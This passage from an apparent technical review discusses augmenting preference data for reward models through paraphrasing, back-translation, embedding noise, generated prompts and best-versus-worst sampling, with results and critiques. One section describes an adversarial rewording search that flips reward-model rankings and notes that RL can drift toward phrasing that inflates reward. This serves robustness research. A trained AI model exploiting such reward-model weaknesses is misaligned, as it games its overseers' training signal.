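All three reward models started from the same language model and trained on HelpSteer2. One used only the original responses, one used paraphrases as extra examples, and one used the penalty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote one paraphrase for each response. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then accuracy on the transformed pairs in reWordBench, averaged over all applicable transformations.

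| Test subset | Standard | Augmented | Regularized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy drops from the original pairs to the transformed ones, and the regularized model has the smallest drop in every row. On Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtle differences between the responses, its drop is about half the standard model's. But lower accuracy on the original pairs accounts for 4.2 of the roughly eight points of improvement, and higher accuracy on the transformed pairs for only 3.6. On Safety, accuracy fell on both sets of pairs, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original ones.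 Wu and colleagues acknowledge in similar terms that a reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly robust by this measure but useless.

They therefore treat transformed accuracy as the better guide to quality, arguing that models may have overfitted the original benchmark. This is plausible for mathematics. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading, so a model can score well by looking for the box. Losing a point or two of original accuracy on Reasoning could mean that the model relies less on this shortcut. Overfitting is harder to use as an explanation for the losses on Chat Hard and Safety, because all three models trained on the same human scores and none trained on RewardBench. A fall of four to six points there looks more like weaker agreement with the judgements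 behind the benchmark.

The Safety results also suggest that the choice of seed data matters. Wu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at safety, so the paraphrases did not train the model on refusals. They also note that it has no coding or arithmetic examples. Transformed accuracy on Reasoning still rose, so the lack of safety examples can't be the whole explanation.

The results for paraphrased test pairs alone are stranger. Training on paraphrases should help most there, and on Chat it cut the drop from 5.0 points to 3.1 with augmentation and 1.4 with the penalty. On Safety the drop fell from 11.8 points to 2.4 and 3.9 respectively, but on Chat Hard it barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.8 and 6.4. Nearly all the gain on Chat Hard came from transformations that don't resemble a paraphrase, such as a prompt that includes the chosen answer along with an instruction to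 ignore it. Perhaps the training made the model less sensitive to surface changes in general. Or perhaps paraphrasing changes which answer is better when the comparison is subtle, in which case a good reward model should change its ranking and some of the remaining drop is not an error. The experiment doesn't include human judgements of the transformed pairs, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

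The evidence shows only that paraphrase training made these reward models more consistent and, on three of the four subsets, more accurate on altered text, while somewhat reducing their accuracy on unaltered text. The penalty improved consistency more than augmentation did, but usually reduced accuracy on unaltered text more as well. A team whose users write much like its annotators might do better with a smaller α, or with none.

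Wu and colleagues also tested whether the regularized reward model leads to better answers. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a language model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In another test, they fine-tuned the language model on the selected responses. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the results from the regularized reward model beat those from the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

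Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so the team repeated the comparison on pairs of responses that differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for selection on two sets of prompts and 52% for fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons and has a standard error of three to five points, so the gain from selection is probably real but the gain from fine-tuning may not be. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases, so the reward model may have picked up some of its habits. A judge from another family would have ruled this out. The win rates also leave out the augmented reward model, so they don't show whether the simpler method would have done as well.

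### Paraphrases that reverse a preference

A reward model that handles most paraphrases correctly may still fail on a few. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines instability as a reversal of the model's ranking after a change that people would consider irrelevant. The model scores the chosen response higher before the change and lower after it, while human preference stays the same. To search for such reversals, a program calculates which words most affect the difference between the two scores and has GPT-4o reword both responses at those places. It repeats this up to 15 times and stops as soon as the ranking flips.

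On harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the search for damaging paraphrases reversed between 31% and 53% of the pairs that four reward models had initially ranked correctly. These figures measure how often a deliberate search can find a damaging paraphrase, not how often ordinary paraphrases cause errors. They matter because reinforcement learning is also a search. During training, a language model will tend to drift towards whatever phrasing raises its reward, even if nobody planned an attack.

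Searching for paraphrases that reverse the reward model's ranking finds model errors, but it also selects for bad paraphrases, so the reversed pairs are risky to use as training data. Suppose 5% of all paraphrases change which response people prefer, and the reward model correctly reverses its ranking on 80% of those but wrongly reverses it on 5% of the rest. Then only 46% of the reversals are correct, and a team that labelled every reversal as a model error would train on nearly as many wrong labels as right ones. The true proportion is unknown because the paper reports no human check of the reworded pairs, and the flippant reply about alcohol is one of its successful reversals.

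The attempts to repair the reward models support the same conclusion. The team decomposed each model's internal activations into thousands of sparse features, each active on only a few inputs, and used those features to train a small correction to the score. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the correction restored the original ranking in 81% to 100% of cases where the reversal came from an added phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", but in only 21% to 65% of cases where it came from a paraphrase. According to the paper, paraphrasing probably disturbs features tied to the meaning of the text. The lower rate would also be expected if some of the paraphrases had changed the meaning.

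A detector trained on the sparse features of one reward model could tell pairs reversed by GPT-4o from untouched pairs with 95% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 73% when Claude did the rewording. The detector had apparently learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o's rewording. A reward model can learn such patterns too, which is a good reason to balance paraphrases across the chosen and rejected sides and perhaps to use more than one paraphraser.

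### Rewording in the model's own style

Sensitivity to wording is worse when a language model serves as its own reward model, as in DPO. Such an implicit reward model scores a response using the probability of each successive word, while an explicit one uses an extra output layer to compute a score from the model's internal representation of the whole response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same preference pairs and loss. The implicit models were less robust when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

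Explicit and implicit scores change differently during training. An update that raises the explicit score of "blot the stain" also tends to raise the score of "dab the stain", because the network represents the two similarly. DPO's implicit score for a response rises only if the probability of those particular words rises. Razin and colleagues show that this may leave the score of a similar response in other words unchanged, or even lower it. They didn't train on paraphrases, but their analysis suggests that DPO has more to gain than an explicit reward model from seeing the same preference in several wordings.

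Bad paraphrases also do more harm in DPO, because it trains the model to write the chosen text. Zhang and colleagues address this by having the model in training do the paraphrasing. Their method, Dynamic Data Transformation (DDT), gives the model a prompt and has it rewrite each of the two existing responses separately, then keeps the original label and runs DPO on the new pair. The method can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Its central assumption is that whether a response looks like the model's own work depends mostly on style, while people's preferences depend mostly on content. If so, rewriting an old pair gives something close to an on-policy pair without a new judgement.

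The table compares DDT with training on the original pairs and on newly sampled responses. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, scored by accuracy. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates against a GPT-4 model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model and test | Before training | Original pairs | New samples | DDT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 41.3% | 48.7% | 50.9% | 51.5% |
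| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.4% | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 17.1% | 27.3% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 20.9% | 30.5% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

DDT beat the original pairs in every experiment, but Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the margin for Llama on AlpacaEval is only 0.6 points. The gains on mathematics are larger, possibly because the original maths pairs differed in style as well as correctness. The chosen solution came from MetaMathQA and the rejected one from the model itself, so DPO could learn to imitate MetaMathQA's style. Rewriting both solutions removed that difference. The chat pairs did not have it, because both responses in each pair already came from one model. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from making the two responses alike in style, and less from making them on-policy.

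DDT worked with Mistral even though Mistral changed the final answer in more than a fifth of the chosen solutions. The preference signal in the remaining pairs must have outweighed the damage. This is encouraging for moderately noisy paraphrases, but discarding the pairs with altered answers would have been easy and might have raised the score further.

The advantage of new samples became clearer after a second round on mathematics, when Llama reached 81.8% with newly sampled responses and 79.8% with DDT, and Mistral reached 54.4% and 52.9%, respectively. New samples can contain new mistakes and solutions, which rewriting the same correct solutions can't supply. DDT is therefore best seen as a way to get more from existing pairs with little extra effort.

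Zhang and colleagues used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to check the labels of the chat pairs. Its preferences matched about 66% of the labels on the original pairs and 79% to 81% after paraphrasing. This increase is hard to interpret. They suggest that rewording may make the quality of a response clearer, but the paraphraser was instructed to preserve quality and saw only one response at a time. If it had succeeded, agreement should have stayed roughly the same. The rewriting must therefore have changed the responses in ways that affected ArmoRM's scores, perhaps by improving good answers and leaving poor ones poor. Higher agreement with a reward model also isn't evidence that people would agree with the labels more often.

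### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Tao and colleagues' method, LENS, makes the noisy copies of embeddings described earlier instead of using a paraphraser. Its encoder reduces each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16 before LENS adds noise, and LENS passes only the copies most plausible under the encoder's learned distribution to the decoder. The researchers then train a small reward model on the original embeddings and the copies.

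The full form of their ordering theorem puts numbers on how much noise a label can survive. With probability at least 1 − δ:

margin of the copy ≥ margin of the original − 2L(Kt + ε)ᵃ

where t = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ))

σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, and t is a limit on how far the noise moves a point. K is the most the decoder can magnify that movement, and ε is the error from compression, so a copy lies within Kt + ε of its original. L and a limit how much the ideal reward function can change over a given distance. Each response's score can therefore change by at most L(Kt + ε)ᵃ, and the factor of two accounts for the worst case, in which the chosen score falls and the rejected score rises.

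LENS uses σ = 0.1 and d = 16, which gives t = 0.64 for 95% confidence. If L, K and a were all 1 and ε were 0.1, the margin could shrink by 1.5, so the theorem's guarantee would cover only pairs that began with a larger margin than that. The guarantee is least useful for close pairs, for which MARS generates the most copies. The theorem also assumes an ideal reward function, which is the best function of its kind for the distribution of human labels, so it can't correct a seed pair that an annotator labelled wrongly.

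In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs and expanded them up to eightfold. They used HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared LENS with a text-based method that samples new responses and ranks them with a reward model, so the experiment did not test it against paraphrasing. To evaluate each method, they used the trained reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to a prompt, then scored the pick with a stronger reward model from the Skywork series.

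| Added data | HH-RLHF, seed pairs only | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, seed pairs only | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New responses, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New responses, small model on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS performed best even though the text methods in the first two rows had an advantage, because the reward model that ranked their new responses was trained on the full datasets of more than 100,000 pairs each. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned language models on responses selected by the competing reward models, and GPT-4 preferred the LENS version 61% of the time. All of these scores come from models, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement.

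Adding random noise directly to the embeddings achieved almost nothing, so noise alone doesn't explain the gain. LENS sends chosen and rejected responses through different final layers of its encoder, and its training objective pushes the two groups apart. When Tao and colleagues made the two sides share every layer, the score on HH-RLHF with fourfold expansion fell from 1.96 to 1.47, barely above the 1.43 without any added data. The copies therefore seem to help because the encoder is trained on which response won and exaggerates the difference, whereas a paraphrase is supposed to preserve it. A wrong label would affect the encoder and, through it, the copies.

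A second theorem by Tao and colleagues is meant to show that LENS improves the reward model once the seed set exceeds about 66 pairs, but the last step of the derivation reverses an inequality. With that corrected, and using their estimates of the constants, the argument supports an improvement only below 66 pairs, because the error from imperfect copies shrinks more slowly than the error from having little data. Tao and colleagues did find gains in experiments with 1,000 pairs or more, so the method works in a range that the theory doesn't cover.

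Unlike paraphrasing, LENS can't supply training data for DPO, which needs actual text. Reviewers also can't read a perturbed embedding to check what advice it now represents, whereas they can easily see that a paraphrase has changed "blot" to "rub".

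## Back-translation in its two forms

Back-translation refers to two different procedures. Round-trip translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, after which the original preference label may no longer fit. Instruction back-translation starts from a human-written text and has a model generate an instruction that the text would answer. The resulting instruction-response pair has no preference label.

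The name comes from machine translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to use text that existed in only one language. To train an English-to-German system, for example, they had a machine translate real German text into English, then used the machine's English as the input and the real German as the output. The machine's mistakes were all in the input, so the system didn't learn to write them. The method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German.

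Instruction back-translation keeps this safeguard because the human text is still the output. Translating a response into another language and back removes the safeguard, so a language model trained with DPO may learn to reproduce the translator's mistakes.

### A wine stain in Spanish

In round-trip translation, a program translates the text into an intermediate language, called the pivot, and back. The team compares each result with the original and discards those whose meaning has changed too much. Versions that come back unchanged are duplicates. The remaining versions keep the original's human label.

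The comparison usually relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings of the two texts point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. A high value mostly means that the texts share a topic and many words, so it is weak evidence that they give the same advice. The invented examples below show how translating the wine pair into Spanish and back could change it.

| Before | After | Effect on the preference |
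|---|---|---|
| Blot the stain with a clean cloth. | Wipe the stain with a clean cloth. | The good advice gets worse. |
| Do not rub it. | Rub it. | A warning becomes an instruction. |
| Wash the shirt in hot water. | Wash the shirt in warm water. | The bad advice gets milder. |
| Don't worry, it'll come out! | There is no cause for concern. | The friendly tone disappears. |

Spanish has no everyday verb that means only "blot", so a translator may settle for *limpiar*, "to clean", which can come back into English as "wipe". Spanish also makes the translator choose between a familiar and a formal "you", and the formal one can affect the rest of the wording. Any of these versions might pass a similarity check. A program can count negations and compare numbers, but noticing the change to "wipe" takes a reader, or a language model asked whether the advice is still the same.

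### Pivots, translators and rounds

Researchers once paid most attention to the choice of pivot language. Ciolino, Noever and Kalin (2021), in *Back Translation Survey for Improving Text Augmentation*, sent 1,000 English tweets through 108 languages with Google Translate. Danish preserved the most wording, with a BLEU score of 0.48 against the original tweets on a scale from 0 to 1, and Tatar the least, with 0.05. The Tatar versions were also furthest from the originals by most of the embedding measures, which suggests that they had lost meaning as well. Low overlap alone wouldn't show this, since a perfect paraphrase can share few phrases with its original.

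The tweets' sentiment scores are more worrying for preference data. A program scored each tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) using a word list. The average change was within 0.04 of zero for every pivot, but the standard deviation was 0.19 for Frisian, one of the safest pivots, and 0.32 for Tatar. Many tweets had therefore become more positive or more negative, and the changes cancelled out in the average. They don't cancel out for a preference label, because it applies to one particular pair. Some of this spread is probably harmless, since swapping synonyms can also change a word-list score.

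Translation has improved since 2021, but unevenly across languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 language models on round trips from English through 29 languages. Quality correlated with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, at 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. The gap for rarer languages is narrowing with newer models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) included politeness, formality and slang in its test. Leading open models scored above 88 on routes through widely used languages and below 50 on routes through low-resource ones, on a scale where scores under 80 call for human review.

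Better translation also produces less varied wording. Skorobogat and colleagues found that when models are told to translate faithfully, they reproduce even awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it out. This suits a translator's customers, but a team using back-translation to get new wording may get its original sentence back.

Some variety comes from grammar rather than error. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that back-translation with the model TranslateGemma split 14.1% of sentences into two or more via Japanese and 3.0% via Russian. With NLLB, an older translation model, the figures were 2.4% and 0.8%, so the translator mattered about as much as the pivot language. Splitting a sentence rarely changes the advice in it, though it would matter if the prompt had asked for one sentence.

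Using different translators for the two directions also adds variety but loses some meaning. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) tried this between Italian and Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, and the round-trip texts were worse when a different model translated them back.

More rounds also add variety, but the errors accumulate. Suppose each round trip independently changes the true preference in 3% of pairs. After five consecutive rounds, about 14% of pairs will have changed at least once. Translating the original pair once through each of five pivots instead gives five versions, each with a 3% chance of a changed preference. A team that wants variety should therefore add pivots before rounds, provided it has a good translator for each pivot.

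### Round trips compared with paraphrasing

A language model can also reword a text directly. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) compared this with back-translation in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*. They tested both on recognising emotions in short Reddit comments, adding data only for the five rarest emotions, and trained two classifiers, DistilBERT and LaBSE. In the table, "words changed" is the share of distinct words across the two versions that appear in only one of them. The last two columns give F1, which combines precision and recall, on the five rare emotions.

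| Added data | Cosine similarity | Words changed | F1, DistilBERT | F1, LaBSE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Plain copies (5×) | – | – | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, one at a time | 0.70 | 82% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Round trips, GPT-4 | 0.85 | 58% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Round trips, DeepL | 0.87 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Round trips, MarianMT | 0.48 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.34 |

DeepL, a commercial translator, kept the most meaning, changed the fewest words and gave the best result for DistilBERT. With LaBSE, one set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases did slightly better. Copying examples unchanged achieved 60% to 70% of DeepL's gain, because it gave rare emotions more weight in training. That part of the gain is unlikely to carry over to preference data, which has no rare class to strengthen because every pair has one winner and one loser.

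In the same experiment, round trips with GPT-4-turbo had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to the originals and were often much longer, so the model was almost certainly not translating properly. F1 still rose to 0.31 with both classifiers. A comment can still express grief even if its subject changes, but a preference label becomes meaningless if one of the responses turns into a different text. Success in classification is therefore poor evidence that round trips are safe for preference pairs.

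### Tests on preference pairs

Direct evidence on preference pairs is scarce. Wu and colleagues included back-translation in reWordBench, their altered version of RewardBench, but used only language-model paraphrases in their training experiments. For the benchmark, they translated prompts and responses from English to Spanish and back five times with OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, retried up to ten times if a text fell short, and left out mathematics and code.

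Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 88% to 74% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, and from 75% to 70% for QRM-Llama3.1-8B. Across seven of the ten reward models in the test, accuracy fell by about 12 points on average, the same as for paraphrases. Deleting a random word from the prompt and from each response lowered no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

Some of this loss could come from round trips that changed which response was better. But if Skywork judged the translated pairs as well as the originals, the round trips would have had to reverse the true preference in about 19% of pairs to lower its accuracy from 90% to 75%. That seems high for texts that passed a similarity check, even after five rounds, so much of the loss probably reflects the reward model's sensitivity to wording.

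The closest test of whether preference labels still hold after back-translation covers only prompts. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) translated prompts from English to Chinese and back and left both responses unchanged. They argue that rewriting the responses could shift the data too far and damage the preference.

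They then checked whether a model trained with DPO still favoured the same response after the prompt changed. When the model was at least 60% confident, it did so for 94% of pairs in TL;DR (summary comparisons) and 97% in HH-RLHF. For closer pairs, where confidence was between 55% and 60%, the published figures imply that the preference held for only about 76% in TL;DR and 87% in HH-RLHF. These are a model's preferences, so they don't establish that people would agree, but they suggest keeping close pairs out of a round-trip expansion.

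Qu and colleagues used the translated prompts as a consistency check, not as extra training pairs. Without human labels, a small network learns to weight the training pairs so that the language model reaches the same confident verdict with either version of the prompt. When they deliberately flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the TL;DR labels, GPT-5.1 preferred their model's summaries to those from ordinary DPO in about 61% of comparisons at each level. A version that learned its weights from 256 carefully checked pairs scored 53%, 62% and 63%, so translated prompts worked about as well as a small clean dataset. Qu and colleagues didn't try paraphrased prompts, which might have worked just as well.

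No study appears to have trained a reward model on round-trip translations of human-labelled responses and then compared its scores with human judgements. For now, the case for round-trip translation over direct paraphrasing is mainly practical. A dedicated translation model is less likely than a chat model to add a greeting or improve a bad answer, because translation leaves less room for invention.

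### Moving preference data into another language

A team with plenty of preference labels in English and none in Zulu might translate its English pairs into Zulu and keep the labels. The model then trains on the Zulu text, and translating that text back into English is a less reliable check of its quality. As Burkert and colleagues note, critics have long objected that a text can return intact from a bad translation. This hardly matters when the team wants only reworded English, because the model doesn't train on the intermediate translation.

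Translation errors can also affect the two responses differently. If a translator handles the plain hot-wash answer well but garbles the more detailed blotting answer, a Zulu speaker may prefer the hot wash. The carried-over label would still favour the blotting answer, which would teach the reward model to prefer garbled text. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), which covers the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe, warns that poor translation can pass errors on to augmented data.

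Having a language model relabel the translated pairs introduces errors of its own. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) gave four judge models the same comparisons in different languages. Translating a comparison, or mixing languages within it, changed the verdict in 10.7% to 14.4% of cases. All four judges were most accurate in English, and GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to the translations rather than the judges, but if such a judge relabelled 10,000 translated pairs, more than a thousand of its verdicts could still differ from those it gave in English.

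Judges may also miss bad grammar. In Burkert and colleagues' test of hard grammatical errors, the best model reached a correlation of 0.36 with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models tended to accept faulty sentences. Such a judge might not penalise a response that back-translation had made ungrammatical.

If the responses already exist in the other language, a team can translate them into English for judging. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to score both translated and original responses. The two sets of scores agreed well for languages with moderate or large amounts of data, but less well for Zulu. Judging in English also hides any errors that the translator corrects, such as ungrammatical sentences in the original.

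Even a perfect translation carries over the preferences of the original annotators. A reply that Americans found warm may be too familiar for a reader in Japan, and no similarity check will detect this. Fresh labels from fluent speakers, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, avoid the problem. A team that can't afford them for the whole dataset could at least have fluent speakers run the same blind check used for paraphrases on a few hundred translated pairs.

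### Writing the question for an existing answer

Instruction back-translation runs in the other direction, from the answer to the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used it to train a model called Humpback. They began with 3,200 good human-written examples, each an instruction with one response, and about 502,000 passages of web text. The procedure had five steps:

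1. Fine-tune the language model LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in reverse, with the response as input and the instruction as output.
2. Use this reversed model to write an instruction for each web passage. For a passage about treating wine stains, it might write "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"
3. Fine-tune another copy of LLaMA on the same examples in the normal direction, and have it rate every new instruction and passage on a five-point scale.
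4. Keep the examples with the highest ratings and fine-tune a better model on them together with the original 3,200.
5. Have the better model rate all the candidates again, then retrain on the new selection.

The strictest cut kept 41,821 examples, or 8% of the candidates. Li and colleagues found that training on more of the selected examples kept improving the model, but training on more unfiltered ones did not improve it.

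GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 84% of comparisons. For LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, the figure was 63%. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4's preferences. Some models trained on the outputs of stronger systems scored higher, including the smaller Vicuna 33B at 89%, so Humpback's main advantage was that it could be trained without a stronger model's outputs.

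Later methods change what the model generates. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) keeps Humpback's generation and filtering steps, then has a language model rewrite the web passage as a better response. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from complete instruction-response examples and generates constraints to add to the instruction. If an answer about wine stains has three steps, the new instruction could ask for exactly three.

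### Adding a second response and a label

All these methods produce an instruction with one response. A preference pair also needs a second response to the same instruction and a label. The simplest approach is to have a language model answer the instruction and mark the human web passage as chosen. This constructed label assumes that the web passage is better. Humpback's ratings don't establish that, because they don't compare the passage with another answer. The passage may well be worse than a current model's answer.

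The two responses would also differ in style. Humpback's selected passages averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the original human-written responses. Li and colleagues evidently expected the styles to differ, because they trained with separate system prompts, one for answering in the style of an AI assistant and the other for answering with knowledge from a web search. If the web passage were always the preferred response, a reward model could score well by recognising web prose and ignoring the advice.

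The later methods offer better-matched pairs. Back-and-forth translation gives a team a web passage and a rewritten version with mostly the same content, although someone still has to check that the rewriting helped. A generated constraint gives a clearer reason for the label. If the instruction asks for exactly three steps, a three-step answer should beat an otherwise similar one with five, and a program can count the steps. Such a pair teaches the reward model to check the number of steps, but provides no evidence about which stain remedy people prefer.

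## Generating new instructions and ranked responses

Instruction back-translation starts from an existing text, so it can only produce prompts that some web page answers. For more control, a team can have a language model write new prompts and generate several responses to each. These responses have no human labels, and the ranking method affects which labels will be wrong and what a reward model might learn instead of quality.

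### Writing new prompts

The standard method for generating new instructions comes from *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in 2023. They began with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. The program discarded any new instruction that shared too many words with one already in the pool and added the rest, which could then serve as examples in later rounds. This process produced about 52,000 instructions.

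A word-overlap check catches near-identical prompts but misses many paraphrases. If the pool already contained "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?", the check would reject the same question about a dress but accept "What removes a merlot stain from a blouse?" Repeats are also unavoidable when a model keeps drawing from a limited range of ideas. If it picked uniformly at random from 10,000 topics, the first 10,000 prompts would cover about 6,300 of them, and the next 10,000 would add only about 2,300. Real models favour some topics heavily, so their coverage grows more slowly.

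Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct in *WizardLM* to make instructions harder. A language model rewrites an existing prompt by adding a constraint, making it more specific or requiring more steps of reasoning. For example, "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?" might become "How do I get a day-old red wine stain out of a silk shirt without bleach?" A separate instruction asks the model for a new, rarer prompt in the same field. Rewriting extends the range of difficulty much more than the range of topics, because four rounds can turn one prompt into five on the same topic.

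To vary who is asking, a program can add a persona to each request. A persona is a short description of an imagined user, such as a waiter or a museum curator, and the model writes a prompt that this person might send. If the topic is stain removal, the waiter might need a clean shirt before the next shift, while the curator might have spilled wine on antique linen. Personas add circumstances that a generic request would miss, but people in different jobs share many everyday problems, so a thousand personas could still produce hundreds of prompts about writing a polite email.

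A taxonomy fixes the mix of topics in advance. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes its taxonomy from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees, keeping 724 of the 816 subjects. For each subject, a language model lists types of question over three rounds of one conversation, so its earlier suggestions remain in the context. It then makes the descriptions of these types clearer and more realistic, and writes prompts from them. Two checks deal with common failures, such as a request to summarise an article that the prompt doesn't include, or a request for something only a person could do.

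GPT-4 produced 27,715 prompts this way and DeepSeek-V2 produced 50,929. Both sets had nearly the same proportions across the catalogue's 12 main disciplines, so the taxonomy largely determined the balance of topics, whichever model wrote the prompts. The taxonomy also determines which topics are missing, since a degree catalogue covers engineering and law but has no obvious place for household tasks such as laundry.

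Generated prompts can be near-duplicates too. When a prompt failed the feasibility check, the model wrote another for the same type of question, and the 27,715 GPT-4 prompts cover only 19,840 types. Jin and colleagues kept one prompt per type for fine-tuning on single responses. Subjects can also overlap, so a chemistry prompt and a textile engineering prompt may both be about why hot water sets a stain.

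### Sampling responses and asking a judge

The simplest way to order two new responses is to ask a language model which is better. Researchers call this RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), although here the term refers only to the labelling. In TaP, 65 models answer every prompt, which gives 2,080 possible pairs. That is too many to judge, so a program sorts the responses into five clusters by their embeddings and keeps one from each, leaving ten pairs. GPT-4 scores both responses in each pair twice, once in each order, for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the one with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The finished dataset has 261,874 pairs.

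Label errors come from the judge. Jin and colleagues had three PhD students label 300 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them 79%, 89% and 84% of the time. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with each student about as often as another student did. Six judge models agreed with one another much more often, between 90% and 96% of the time. Their mistakes probably overlap, so a second model would probably catch fewer of them than a second person would.

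A reward model trained on these labels can learn the judge's stylistic preferences. TaP makes this unnecessarily easy because it always keeps GPT-4's own response as one of the five. GPT-4 therefore judges its own response in four of the ten pairs for each prompt. Even if it judged fairly, its response would often be the best of the five, so the reward model could often guess the label by recognising GPT-4's style.

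Jin and colleagues compared TaP with two existing Chinese preference datasets, one labelled by people and one by AI. They trained ten starting models on each dataset with DPO, and the version trained on TaP scored highest for all ten, with GPT-4o as the judge. These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they don't show how much its broader coverage contributed, because TaP is also at least 15 times larger than either of the other datasets and no experiment removed only the taxonomy.

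### Taking the best and worst of many samples

Judges make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so another approach is to avoid close comparisons. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". The method has four steps:

1. Train a base preference model on the human-labelled pairs.
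2. Sample N responses to each unlabelled prompt from the language model that will later go through reinforcement learning.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst responses, and label them as chosen and rejected.
4. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human and generated pairs.

The base model compares two responses at a time instead of scoring each one. Judging every pair among the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so the program runs an elimination tournament. It compares winners with other winners, and losers with other losers, until one winner and one loser remain.

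Pace and colleagues also prove a bound on the label error. If the base model's preference probability is always within ε of the true one, then as N grows, the probability that people would prefer the chosen response is at least 1 − 2ε. The program picks the pair with the highest estimated probability. The model may overestimate that pair's probability by up to ε and underestimate the probability for the pair people would find clearest by up to another ε. The bound is 90% when ε is 0.05 and falls to 50%, the same as chance, when ε is 0.25.

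The proof requires at least one pair of responses on which people would be certain to agree. If a model always gives reasonable stain advice, people might prefer the better response in even the clearest pair only 70% of the time, and the bound falls to 0.7 − 2ε. The limit on ε also has to hold for every pair, including unusual ones. This is hard to satisfy because choosing the most extreme of 64 scores tends to select responses whose scores are wrong.

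The main experiments used TL;DR summaries and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model in both roles. A smaller experiment used Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback. Half of the labelled pairs trained the base model, and the prompts from the other half served as unlabelled prompts. The table gives results for TL;DR. "Clear pairs" are those on which annotators were confident. The win rate is how often a small preference model, trained on separate human labels, preferred the reward model's pick of 64 responses to a single ordinary response.

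| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on clear pairs | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus two samples, ordered by the base model | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best and random sample | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
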